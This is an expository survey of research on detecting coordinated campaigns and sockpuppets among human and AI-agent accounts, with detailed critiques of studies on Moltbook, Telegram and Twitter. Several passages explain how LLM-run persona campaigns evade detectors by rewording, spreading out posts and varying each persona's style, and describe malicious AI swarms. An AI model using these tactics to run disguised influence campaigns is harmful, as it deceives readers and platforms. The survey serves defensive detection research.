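Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a method that many later studies follow. It assumes that people who have nothing to do with each other act somewhat independently, so surprising similarity is evidence of coordination. The steps are:

1. Choose a *trace*, a kind of behaviour in which a common plan would show. It might be the links that accounts share, the images they post, the posts they reshare or the times at which they act.
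2. Drop accounts with too little activity to compare.
3. Join each remaining account to every item it used.
4. Give rare items more weight than popular ones, since it means little that two accounts mention the same celebrity.
5. Compare the weighted lists of every pair of accounts, and join the two accounts with a tie as strong as their similarity.
6. Cut the weak ties.
7. Read off the groups. Accounts belong to the same group if a chain of remaining ties joins them.
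8. Inspect the groups by hand to see what they are doing.

Pacheco and colleagues tried this on several tactics. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, they compared the images that accounts posted. They kept accounts with at least five image tweets and the strongest 1% of ties between accounts, and found three groups totaling 315 accounts, one supporting the protesters and two opposing them. To find accounts promoting cryptocurrencies, they compared the half-hour periods in which accounts tweeted. In tweets from before and after the 2018 US midterm elections, they linked accounts that had posted identical sequences of at least five hashtags on the same day, and found 1,809 accounts.

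The largest group on one of those days had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. Their owners had presumably signed up for this, so the coordination was real but not necessarily objectionable. Many of the coordinated accounts had low, human-like bot scores, including the majority in two of the three cases that Pacheco and colleagues could score. Botometer's scores are unreliable, as the checks on its flags showed, but a search for bots alone would have missed those groups.

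Weber and Neumann (2021), in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media*, run a similar procedure on short, successive time windows, which suits groups that act together only briefly. They look for behaviour they describe as typical in nature but anomalous in degree. Their opening example shows that an anomalous degree of coordination may be weak evidence of a group's purpose. After the 2020 US election, dozens of accounts tweeted, in nearly the same words, that they were divorcing a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving away. The accounts weren't automated, and Weber and Neumann can't tell whether this was an operation to undermine trust in the election or a group of people sharing a joke.

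### What the feed does to similarity

Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts and the trace is the threads they comment on. Accounts A, B and C have each commented on four threads. A and B have three threads in common, while A and C have one. If every thread counts equally, cosine similarity, the usual measure, is for these accounts the number of shared threads divided by four. A and B score 0.75, and A and C score 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, A and B count as a suspicious pair.

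Now suppose that the three threads A and B share were at the top of everybody's feed. Half of all accounts commented on them, while each of the other threads drew ten accounts. Step 4 of the method usually gives an item the weight log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n the number that used the item. The popular threads get a weight of 0.69 and the others 4.61. For accounts that use each item once, the similarity is

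(sum of squared weights of the shared items) / √(sum of squared weights of one account's items × the same sum for the other account)

This lowers the score of A and B to 0.06 and raises that of A and C to 0.48.

The weighting fails, though, if the feed shows the three threads to everybody and only 20 accounts comment on them, because the threads then look rare even though everyone saw them.

| The three threads that A and B share | A and B | A and C |
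|---|---|---|
| Count the same as any other thread | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Were shown to everybody, and 500 accounts commented | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Were shown to everybody, and 20 accounts commented | 0.68 | 0.28 |

Overlap in the threads that accounts choose is more suspicious when they had more threads to choose from. Suppose a feed shows 1,000 accounts the same ten threads, and each account picks three at random. Any two accounts have a 1 in 120 chance of picking the same three, so about 4,160 of the 499,500 possible pairs will match perfectly without any coordination. If the accounts picked from 1,000 threads instead, the expected number of perfect matches would be 0.003, so even one would deserve a close look.

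Pacheco and colleagues suggest randomly shuffling the links between accounts and items to measure how much similarity would arise by chance. On a platform with a shared feed, the shuffle would have to assign each account only items it was shown. The platform company can look up those items, but outside researchers usually can't, so their comparisons tend to assume that accounts act more independently than a shared feed allows.

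### Choosing the cut-off

Many studies keep a fixed share of the strongest ties, but that share varies widely. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, applied Pacheco's method to about 4.5 million tweets from the start of that war. They built five networks, from retweeted accounts, hashtags, links, words and images, and kept one tie in 100,000, whereas Pacheco and colleagues had kept one in 100 or one in 200. Their cutoff left 541 accounts in 11 groups.

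A rule that flags the strongest 0.5% of ties between accounts will always flag some accounts, even on a platform where nobody coordinates. It can rank suspects but can't show whether any of them are coordinating.

*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) used the data to set cut-offs for accounts that shared links on X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US election. Cinus and colleagues raised the cut-offs step by step and measured the density of the loosest remaining group, which is the share of its possible ties that were present. They stopped where the density changed sharply, on the theory that only tightly knit groups were left. This avoids choosing an arbitrary percentage, but a density threshold can't distinguish a campaign from a crowd that read the same news. For similar text, they used fixed cut-offs from earlier work.

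Elmas and colleagues checked 191 heavily amplified posts from their 11 groups and judged 12 misleading, all from three groups. The other groups were mostly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or appeals for humanitarian aid, which is a reason for caution about banning accounts just because they are linked.

### Results on known campaigns

Twitter used to publish the tweets of accounts it had removed as state-linked operations, which gave researchers something close to ground truth. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used campaigns from China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, with 49 million tweets in all. They compared these accounts with ordinary users who tweeted about the same subjects in the same periods. They tested five traces, first with the cut-offs from earlier studies and then with the cut-offs that worked best on the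 labelled data.

| Trace | AUC, earlier cut-offs | AUC, best cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Retweeting the same accounts quickly | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Retweeting the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

With the earlier cut-offs, four of the five traces were within a tenth of guessing, and similar text was slightly worse than guessing. The best cut-offs help, but to find them an investigator must already know which accounts belong to the campaign. Luceri and colleagues also tried synchronised posting times but dropped them because they identified so few campaign accounts.

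Combining the traces worked much better. Luceri and colleagues linked two accounts if any of the five traces linked them, then ranked accounts by centrality, which is high for an account with ties to many other well-connected accounts. This gave an AUC of 0.84. A classifier trained on each account's position in the combined network reached 0.95.

These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the data included the campaign accounts' full histories but at most 100 tweets from each ordinary user. The Chinese accounts averaged about 2,700 tweets, compared with 46 for their control group. An account with thousands of tweets has far more chances to match another account, so centrality may partly measure how much data was available for each account.

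Performance also depends on the campaign's tactics. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compares methods on known campaigns and finds that methods relying on one kind of trace do well only if the campaign left that trace. Counting shared retweets, for example, failed on an Iranian campaign. Twitter's lists of campaigns are also an imperfect benchmark. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) points out that a method is penalized for finding a real campaign that Twitter missed. The lists are at least as likely to make methods look better than they are, because they contain only campaigns that Twitter's staff could find, which are probably the easier ones.

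### Bursts on Moltbook

*MoltGraph* uses a simpler rule, designed for a forum. It counts a coordination episode when at least five different agents comment on or upvote the same item within ten minutes, soon after the item appears. Overlapping windows are merged into one episode. In data from 11,874 agents over the 30 days ending on 26 February 2026, the rule identified 5,479 episodes on posts and 13 on comments. The average episode on a post involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes.

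MoltGraph then compared posts that had such a burst with posts from the same submolt and about the same time that didn't. Posts with a burst got 506% more comments and votes in their first five days, or about six times as many. They also had 243% more exposure, estimated from how often posts appeared in saved copies of the site's feeds. The paper presents both figures as associations and doesn't claim that the bursts caused the extra attention.

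The engagement figure is partly true by construction, because the comments and votes in the burst also count towards the five-day total, while the comparison posts by definition had no burst. Posts in the dataset average fewer than two comments, so a post with a burst starts well ahead. Some posts may also have attracted both the burst and the later comments simply because the feed put them at the top.

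The exposure figure doesn't fit the size of the sample. The team saved 31 copies of the feeds, about two a day, with 3,100 entries in total, and reports that 87% of the coordinated posts appeared in at least one copy. But 3,100 entries can't include 87% of 5,479 different posts, so either many episodes happened on the same posts or the percentage refers to a much smaller set.

Known system accounts inflate both figures. Matt Schlicht, Moltbook's founder, shares an X handle with 2,328 of the agents, which the team attributes to maintenance and testing. Without these agents' activity, the number of coordinated posts falls from 5,479 to 2,375, the engagement lift to 365% and the exposure lift to 105%. Maintenance and testing may therefore account for more than half of the coordinated posts the rule found.

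The number of episodes also changes oddly with the rule:

| | At least 3 agents | At least 5 agents | At least 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 minutes | 7,485 | 3,040 | 3,211 |
| Within 10 minutes | 5,010 | 5,479 | 2,058 |

A stricter rule can't qualify more posts, because every burst of seven agents is also a burst of five. It might still produce more episodes, because a loose rule can merge several bursts on one post into one long episode, while a stricter rule keeps them separate. But the team elsewhere treats 5,479 as a number of posts, and if it is, merging can't explain the increase. The team's chosen default, five agents in ten minutes, also gives the largest lifts of the six settings.

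For training a detector, the labels matter more than the lifts, and the labels depend on Moltbook's spam flags. An item counts as a coordinated target if the site marked it as spam and it drew a burst, and an agent counts as coordinated if it repeatedly took part in such bursts. The team warns that the flags can be late, incomplete or biased, and that agents without the label may still be coordinated. A detector trained on these labels would partly learn to imitate Moltbook's spam filter.

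### Duplicate posts and matching hours

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used data from Moltbook's first nine days to look for clusters of agents with the same operator. They used four signs: identical posts or comments under different names, activity in the same ten-minute periods, names that differ only by a number, and agents that reply to themselves. Of about 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nearly one in seven agents belongs to a coordinated campaign.

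That is more than the signs can support. An agent that replies to itself hasn't coordinated with anyone, yet 1,183 agents are on the list for doing so, some perhaps for that reason alone. Numbered names are the strongest sign. The largest family, coalition_node_, has 141 members, and 141 strangers are unlikely to have chosen that name independently. Proving that one controller runs them still takes other evidence, and someone who numbers their accounts isn't trying very hard to hide that they are connected.

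The largest set of duplicates is a line of code that mints a cryptocurrency token called CLAW. It appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. One operator may have run them all, but a minting command presumably has to follow a fixed format, so 136 owners who each wanted the token would also have posted identical text. Pacheco and colleagues give a similar example from human platforms, where thousands of strangers post the same sentence by using the share buttons on news sites. Duplicates can also come from one account. Just over half of all comments in the data were exact copies of a template, and the most common template, which appeared 10,637 times, seems to come mainly from a single agent called botcrong.

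Zhang and colleagues compared when agents were active by listing the ten-minute periods in which each one was active. For each pair, they divided the number of periods the two agents shared by the number in which either was active. The result was above 0.5 for 160 pairs. The top pair, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, shared 61 of 64 periods.

On a human platform, 61 out of 64 would be extraordinary, but Moltbook at the time told its agents to check in every four hours. Four hours contain 24 ten-minute periods, so if starting times are spread evenly, two unrelated agents that post at every check have a 1 in 24 chance of landing in the same period every time. Ninety such agents would form 4,005 pairs, about 167 of which would match almost perfectly, so they could produce as many such pairs as Zhang and colleagues found among all 27,270 agents. On the half-hourly schedule that the site introduced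 later, the chance rises to 1 in 3. VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness may well have one owner, and their names seem to belong together, but matching posting times alone are weak evidence of that.

Zhang and colleagues add that the signs they looked for are superficial and may miss more sophisticated coordination. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than their 13.7%.

### Similar behaviour without a plan

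Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, had the ground truth that Moltbook researchers lack, because they built the campaign themselves. They simulated a network like X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a new hashtag. The other 40 imitated real Twitter users, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it. The simulation ran for 50 rounds, three times for each of three set-ups:

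- *Common goal*: the ten campaign agents knew the goal but not who else was working on it.
- *Teammate awareness*: they also knew the names of the other nine.
- *Collective decision-making*: in addition, every five rounds they reviewed their results in a private channel and proposed tactics, which a separate agent condensed into a shared strategy.

| Measure, campaign agents only | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decisions | Ordinary agents |
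|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reshares that went to other campaign agents | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of possible ties within the group that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of the text of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Similarity in which posts they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that telling agents who their allies were worked nearly as well as having them plan together. On most of these measures, the meetings added little or nothing. If that holds outside the simulation, investigators can't count on finding a channel where the accounts agree on their tactics, since a list of names in each prompt may be enough to coordinate them. The comparison isn't entirely clean, though, because according to the main text the agents received no coordination guidelines, while the appendix describes the prompt that names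 their allies as adding "explicit instructions for coordination".

For detection, the column on the left matters more. Even agents that didn't know they had allies wrote far more alike than the ordinary agents did, and overlapped two and a half times as much in what they reshared. They shared one model and one set of instructions, while each ordinary agent had a separate profile. Orlando and colleagues intended these ten to be a campaign, so a detector that flagged them would be right. But nothing in the set-up required a common owner, and agents run by ten strangers who had downloaded the same prompt from a forum would have behaved the same way.

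Many agents on Moltbook are in a milder version of that position, since they share the same default software, instruction file and feed. People also act alike without a plan when something big happens. In Telegram channels that covered the Middle East, messages about the conflict rose to ten times their usual daily number on 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel. Unlike such events, shared defaults influence agents every day.

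The simulation had only ten campaign agents, so few ties were possible and the better-informed groups had little room to differ from each other. It also used one model, one hashtag and three runs per set-up. Orlando and colleagues measured how coordinated the agents were but did not test whether a detector would have found them.

### Plans that don't show

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran that kind of test in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025 (the source of the figure for 13 June), and inserted campaigns written by an LLM, so they knew exactly which channels were part of a campaign. They varied the wording, timing and number of the messages.

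Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed when a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out in time or left out the links. A controller with an LLM can easily do all of this. The one detector that still worked compared the meaning of messages. It found loud campaigns, even when each channel posted in a different language, but missed quiet ones. It also wrongly flagged some political perspectives more often than others.

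Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram, with an LLM playing every channel. Every detector failed, including the one that compared meanings. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. They were this similar even though each was given the posting history of a different real channel, including its language and topics.

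The simulation failed as a copy of Telegram, as its makers say, but it may be a fair preview of an agent-only platform. Giving personas different biographies is apparently not enough to make them write differently. Writing on Moltbook should be more varied, since the agents' owners choose their own models and write their own prompts. The difference may be small, though, because half of Moltbook's comments are copies of templates. On Chirper.ai, where one company's software runs every agent, the background similarity between accounts is probably even higher.

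Coordination detection can therefore make opposite errors on the same platform. It can mistake a hundred unrelated agents running on default settings for a campaign, and it can miss a real campaign whose controller gives each persona its own model, character, schedule and wording. The people with the most to hide are also the most likely to vary their personas this way, so a detector that relies on general similarity will tend to flag careless users and miss the campaigns that were deliberately disguised.

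### The case for watching coordination anyway

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in January 2026, argues that platforms should watch for coordination more closely than they do now. Its 22 authors include Menczer, who helped to develop the standard method. They describe a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, with little human supervision. They want platforms to run detectors continuously on live traffic, with public audits, and call this the first line of defence.

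Their main argument is that a company can remove accounts for pretending to be independent without deciding whether their posts are true. It only has to show that the accounts aren't independent, whereas decisions about which posts are false will look partisan to somebody. The argument carries over well to AI-persona platforms because it doesn't depend on whether an account is AI.

There is also reason to think that a campaign can't hide completely. Schroeder and colleagues warn of a false impression that many unconnected people agree. To create it, the accounts have to push the same point to the same readers within a limited time. A controller can change the wording and the hours, but the campaign stops working if the accounts no longer converge on anything. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's results partly fit this, since their loud campaigns could still be detected by meaning. Missing a quiet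 campaign does little harm if it also persuades few people, but Schroeder and colleagues fear that agents which stay in a community for months could gradually shift its views. Nobody has measured whether they can.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt parts of their own proposal and call patterns of coordination "imperfect fingerprints". Varied posting rhythms can defeat detectors that look for synchrony, genuine grassroots movements also come in bursts, and attackers could train a swarm to reproduce the statistics of a real movement. They add that people who openly use a personal AI to take part in politics, perhaps because they lack the time or the language, would be easy to mistake for a swarm. They want detection to make manipulation slower and more expensive, and don't expect it to stop everything. They also don't trust companies to do it voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity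 figures that bring in advertising.

One of their remedies is to test detectors against simulated swarms in synthetic networks. The Telegram experiment suggests caution. A detector may fail in such a test because the simulated bystanders are too alike, or succeed because nobody disguised the simulated campaign. Inserting simulated campaigns into real data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis also did, avoids the first problem.

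On a platform with both human and AI accounts, the assumption that accounts act independently still roughly holds among those that claim to be people, so if forty of them praise the same product in the same hour, they deserve attention.

On an agent-only platform, the baseline for detecting coordination has to be other agents. Investigators could compare a suspicious group with agents that use the same model and schedule and saw the same threads, and look for similarity that these shared conditions don't explain. Default settings would explain why forty agents all comment on the top thread, but not why they all find an obscure thread about one token.

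The company can also run an experiment, because it controls the feed. It could show the suspected agents different threads for a few days. Agents that were only following the feed would start posting in different threads, while agents with a list of targets would keep turning up in the same places. Outside researchers can't do this, and none of the studies above had that kind of access. The experiment would miss a controller who tells agents to push a message in whatever thread is at the top, since those agents would also end up in different threads while still repeating the message.

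## Linking several accounts to one controller

Accounts can act together without having the same controller. The users of Backfire Trump, for example, presumably each ran their own account. To show that accounts are sockpuppets, an investigator needs evidence of a common controller. On human platforms, that evidence has come from shared IP addresses and devices, posts in the same threads and at the same hours, and writing style. Usually only the platform company can see the IP addresses and devices.

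### Sockpuppets in comment sections

*An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) used data from Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites. The data covered everything users had done on nine sites, including CNN, Breitbart and NPR. It included 62.7 million posts by 2.9 million accounts, with an anonymised IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) for each post.

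Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets, so Kumar and colleagues wrote a rule based on the practice of Wikipedia's administrators. The rule treated two accounts as one person's if they posted from the same IP address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other, in at least three discussions. Before applying it, the researchers removed the most-used 5% of addresses, since a whole company or country might share one, and the 5% of accounts with the most addresses. They identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, mostly pairs.

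The rule behind these labels would miss a person who used a separate connection for each account, and it might wrongly link two people in one household who discuss the same topic on the same site. But the email addresses, which the rule ignored, support the labels. They were 50% more similar within pairs of sockpuppets than within random pairs of users. Display names were only 25% more similar, so people seem to have disguised the names, which other users could see.

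Kumar and colleagues then trained random forests for two tasks. The first was to tell a sockpuppet from an ordinary user who had posted about as often and in the same discussions. Using posting activity, the community's reactions and the text itself, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.68. The second task was to decide which of two accounts had the same owner as a known sockpuppet. Here the AUC was 0.91, or 0.86 using activity alone.

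Pairs of sockpuppets are easier to detect than single ones, because a single sockpuppet looks much like anyone else who comments on the news. Sockpuppets' sentences averaged 12.4 words, compared with 12.9 for ordinary users, and they used "I" only slightly more often. Two sockpuppets with the same owner, however, appeared together in 6.6 comment threads on average, compared with 0.3 for random pairs, and voted on each other's posts 9.4 times, compared with 0.4.

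The score for pairs probably overstates how well the classifier would work in practice, though. The labelling rule selected accounts that had posted in the same discussions, and one of the classifier's features was the number of threads the two accounts shared. The task also starts with one of the pair already caught and the search for the other narrowed to two candidates. CNN's comment section had 846,436 accounts, so a test that wrongly linked 1% of them to a known sockpuppet would produce about 8,460 false matches.

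### Wikipedia's investigations

On Wikipedia, volunteers pick out the accounts to compare. The site expects each person to have one account but does not enforce this technically, according to *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013). An editor who suspects sockpuppetry opens a case and argues it before an administrator. If the edits don't settle the matter, one of a few trusted volunteers, called checkusers, can look up the accounts' IP addresses. If the administrator is convinced, the accounts are suspended and the case goes into a public archive.

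Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, collected 23,610 archived cases to see how much of this work a program could do. They used the short messages in which editors describe their edits. For comparison, they took messages by other editors from the same articles and periods.

Earlier systems pooled all the cases and learned how sockpuppets write in general, which is of limited use for recognising one particular person. Raszewski and De Kock instead trained a model to adapt quickly to each new person. For each case, the program briefly trains a copy of the model, then moves the original's weights a fifth of the way towards the copy's. After about 12,000 cases, the original is a good starting point for learning a new writer's style from a few examples.

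For each test case, the model learned from the busiest sockpuppet's messages and then tried to identify messages by the other accounts in the group. It reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the same network without this preparation and 0.63 for the older approach of merging cases. Sockpuppets wrote about 69% of the messages it flagged and roughly a third of all messages in the data.

Those scores are for single messages, so combining an account's messages might improve them. However, about a quarter of all edits had no message, which gives a style detector no text to analyze. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the program can add evidence to a case or prompt one but can't replace human investigators, because after a wrong verdict someone loses an account they may value. They also warn that it could expose harmless second accounts, including those of editors who keep their political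 work separate for safety. They did not test it on LLM-written messages.

### Why writing style gave people away

Kumar and colleagues found that sockpuppet owners did not generally keep one respectable account and another for misbehaving. Two accounts with the same owner were more alike in word length, readability, pronouns and function words (such as "of", "but" and "which") than either was to a comparable ordinary user. People choose what to write about, but few keep track of how often they write "which", so the habit carries over into every account they use.

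Recent LLMs can identify an author from such habits without a list of suspects. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it, without web access or samples of anyone's writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right username for 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments too recent to have been in its training data. It was right 69% of the time for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, and 2% of the time for people who had not posted there.

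Desai and colleagues did not test sockpuppets, but their results suggest that a prolific poster who opens a second account and types its posts by hand may be recognisable from just one of those posts. Fable 5.2's reported confidence also helps to separate good answers from bad ones. Its answers with a confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time.

Passing the text through an LLM removes much of this evidence. Desai and colleagues had another model paraphrase the texts to hide the author's style. On private reviews of scientific papers, the accuracy of two detectors fell from about 41% to about 15%. On Reddit, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. The remaining accuracy probably came largely from content, since a paraphrase keeps the writer's subjects and opinions. Among public reviews that a commercial detector had classified as AI-written, the models named the reviewer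 only 1–4% of the time.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) found a similar effect in personal narratives averaging 244 words that LLMs had rewritten. Even with the LLM that preserved style best, more than 85% of the rewritten versions could not be matched to their originals by style. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a standard way to measure the loss. Researchers would train a program to recognise authors from their original writing and see how many percentage points of accuracy it loses on rewritten messages. The result would depend on the program, the texts and the rewriting instructions as well as the assistant, so it can't give one figure for how well an assistant hides its users.

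A company that hosts AI personas might try to compare the instructions that people type, since those are still in their own words. The evidence that this works is weak so far. In *PromptPrint* (2026), a method that tried to identify people by the style of their prompts to LLMs ranked the right person first only 24.9% of the time. People write differently when they ask for code than when they ask a factual question. The company may also have very little text to compare, because a persona's description may be the only thing its owner types.

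### One model, many characters

When an LLM writes all the posts, a shared style is weak evidence that accounts have the same controller, for the same reasons as other kinds of similarity. Accounts with different controllers can write alike by default, and one controller can deliberately vary the style across its accounts.

It is uncertain how much of a model's style survives a change of character. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that a model had written as different personas, such as a conservative and a left-leaning one. The personas chose different content but used function words in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's identity stays stable, but two unrelated encyclopedia articles would probably also score high, because words like "the", "of" and "and" are so common. *Benchmark of stylistic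 variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cites research showing that LLMs have recognisable default styles but can also play characters with diverse writing styles.

Individual agents on Moltbook are easy to recognise. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to attribute texts to the right one of 50 authors, where random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The classifier was right for 89.6% of texts on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. The agents' greater output doesn't explain the gap, since the figures were 80.0% and 30.4% with only ten texts per author on each site. Subject matter doesn't fully explain it either. When the classifier had only eight measures of style, such as sentence length and the rate of exclamation marks, it was right for 48.6% of texts on Moltbook and 14.7% on Reddit.

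Agents probably stand out because each works from fixed instructions. For example, post length varied 36% less for an agent than for a Reddit user. But this makes only the agent recognisable, not its owner. If an owner writes a different character for each of fifty agents, the classifier will tend to separate them as if they had different owners. Goyal and colleagues could not check this because they did not know who owned which agent.

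*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) suggests treating it as a warning sign when an account keeps the same opinions and rhetoric across very different conversations, as AI personas do. This might help to find covert AI accounts on a human platform. But on an AI-persona platform, designers intend each character to be stable, and that stability doesn't show how many characters one controller has.

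*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) measured how a controller's changes of style affect attempts to link simulated attacks, carried out by LLM agents, to the attackers behind them. In one test, a detector had to link sessions that one attacker ran in different styles and keep apart sessions that different attackers ran in the same style.

| Evidence used in the mismatched test | AUC |
|---|---|
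| Writing style only | 0.20 |
| Structure of the session only | 0.69 |
| The full method | 0.57 |

An AUC of 0.20 is much worse than guessing, because the detector mostly linked the wrong sessions. Adding style to better evidence probably also made the full method less accurate. On 160 public sessions without this deliberate mismatch, style alone reached an AUC of 0.72. The sessions were attacks rather than social media personas, and the mismatch test was designed to be hard and had only 120 sessions. But a controller can create the same mismatch on a social network by adding one line to each persona's instructions.

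Imitating a person's style can make them look like the author of text they didn't write. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, given only the username and the community, and then asked it who had written them. Of 166 users whom the model knew well and had identified from their real comments, it named 74 from at least one of two imitations. A person or a different detector might be harder to fool, but a match in style is no longer good evidence that the same person wrote both texts.

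### Identifying the model

Detectors are much better at identifying the company whose model wrote a text than at linking accounts. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They asked five models to identify the source of each text without giving them a list of options.

| Model used as detector | Right developer, texts by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI models | Right developer, texts by the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
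|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Exact versions are hard to identify partly because a detector has little information about models released after its training. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. Developers can also train a model on the output of another company's model, which passes on some of its style. The three best detectors attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Choosing from a short list of models is easier. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites a classifier that distinguished code by five LLMs with 95.4% accuracy. The texts in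 Desai and colleagues' test were in the models' own styles and mostly longer than a social media comment, so the results for personas could be worse.

Even a perfect result would identify the model's supplier, not the customer using it. Millions of people use Claude, and one controller can run some personas on Claude and others on Gemini. A match is stronger evidence of a shared controller when fewer agents use the model. Suppose a share q of all agents use a given model. If one agent uses it, a second agent with the same controller will probably use it too, while an unrelated agent will do so with probability q. The match therefore multiplies the odds of a shared controller by at most 1/q. That factor is 2.5 for a model that 40% of agents use and 100 for one that 1% use. But if the second agent came from a search of 50,000, even a factor of 100 would raise odds of about 1 in 50,000 only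 to about 1 in 500.

The developer or hosting service that runs the model has better evidence, because it knows which customer account paid for each piece of text. But Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that it can't see what the agent does with that text, while the platform that can see this doesn't know which model account is behind the agent.

Chocron and colleagues propose a *canary*, a distinctive signal, such as an invented reference code, that an authorised investigator places in content the agent will read. The agent passes the code to its model, and the model's vendor finds the account by searching its logs for the code within a narrow time window. Because a controller might filter out odd codes, they also designed canaries from properties the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. In their tests on working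 agents, simple codes gave near-perfect detection when nobody was trying to evade them.

An investigator could send a different canary to each account in a suspicious group and ask the vendor whether they all appear in the same customer's logs. Moltbook is well placed to do this because its agents regularly fetch a file from its server. But the method doesn't work for models that controllers run on their own machines, and a controller can evade it by opening several accounts with several vendors. A service that runs agents for a thousand customers through one vendor account would look like a single controller. The vendor also has to agree to search its customers' logs, which raises privacy, legal and cost questions.

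### Who owned Moltbook's agents

For a few days, outsiders could see directly who owned each agent on Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers found a database key in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The database lacked the access rules that normally make such a key harmless, so the researchers could read everything in it. The figure of about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88, comes from its table of owners. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so anyone could have created millions of agents with a short program. Wiz reported the flaw on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook closed the last gap early the next day.

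The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* interprets these figures as heavy centralisation behind a large headline number. That is fair for registrations, but the average of 88 doesn't show what a typical owner did. One person with a script could have registered half a million agents while most owners had one. *The Moltbook Illusion* counted only 55,932 accounts with at least one post by 10 February, compared with 1.5 million registered. That is just over three for each owner Wiz counted, and the number of owners had probably grown by then, so the true ratio was presumably lower.

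The 17,000 figure is also an imperfect count of people. Owners claim an agent through an X account, and one person can have several accounts, so the number of people could be smaller. Some agents have never had an owner claim them, so their controllers may be missing from the count.

Outsiders can now make a rough version of this count without a leak. Moltbook shows the owner's X handle on each claimed agent's profile, and *MoltGraph* includes the handles in its dataset, which let it tie 2,328 agents to Schlicht. A researcher who suspects a group of agents can first check whether they have the same declared owner. Controllers who want to hide the connection will leave their agents unclaimed or use a separate handle for each, and then the researcher has to look for behavioural evidence.

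### Twelve seconds apart

Ning Li found such evidence among Moltbook's busiest commenters. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments that Li analysed for this purpose, or 32.4%. Their share of the whole site was probably smaller. Li's full collection holds about 12% of the 3.86 million comments posted by 10 February, and if the four accounts wrote no other comments, they account for 3.4% of the total.

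Nearly all of the four accounts' comments with usable timestamps came on 5 February. The accounts mostly chose new posts with fewer than ten upvotes and commented about 12 minutes after publication on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. On 877 posts, more than one of the four commented. The median gap between their comments on these posts was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute.

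A shared feed can send unrelated agents to the same post, but it doesn't easily explain gaps this short. If two accounts each commented after a random delay averaging 12 minutes, independently and with exponentially distributed delays, the median gap would be about eight minutes and only 8% would be under a minute. Short gaps would be more common if most of the delays were much shorter than the average. Still, the simplest explanation is a single script that goes through a list of posts and comments on each one from several accounts in turn.

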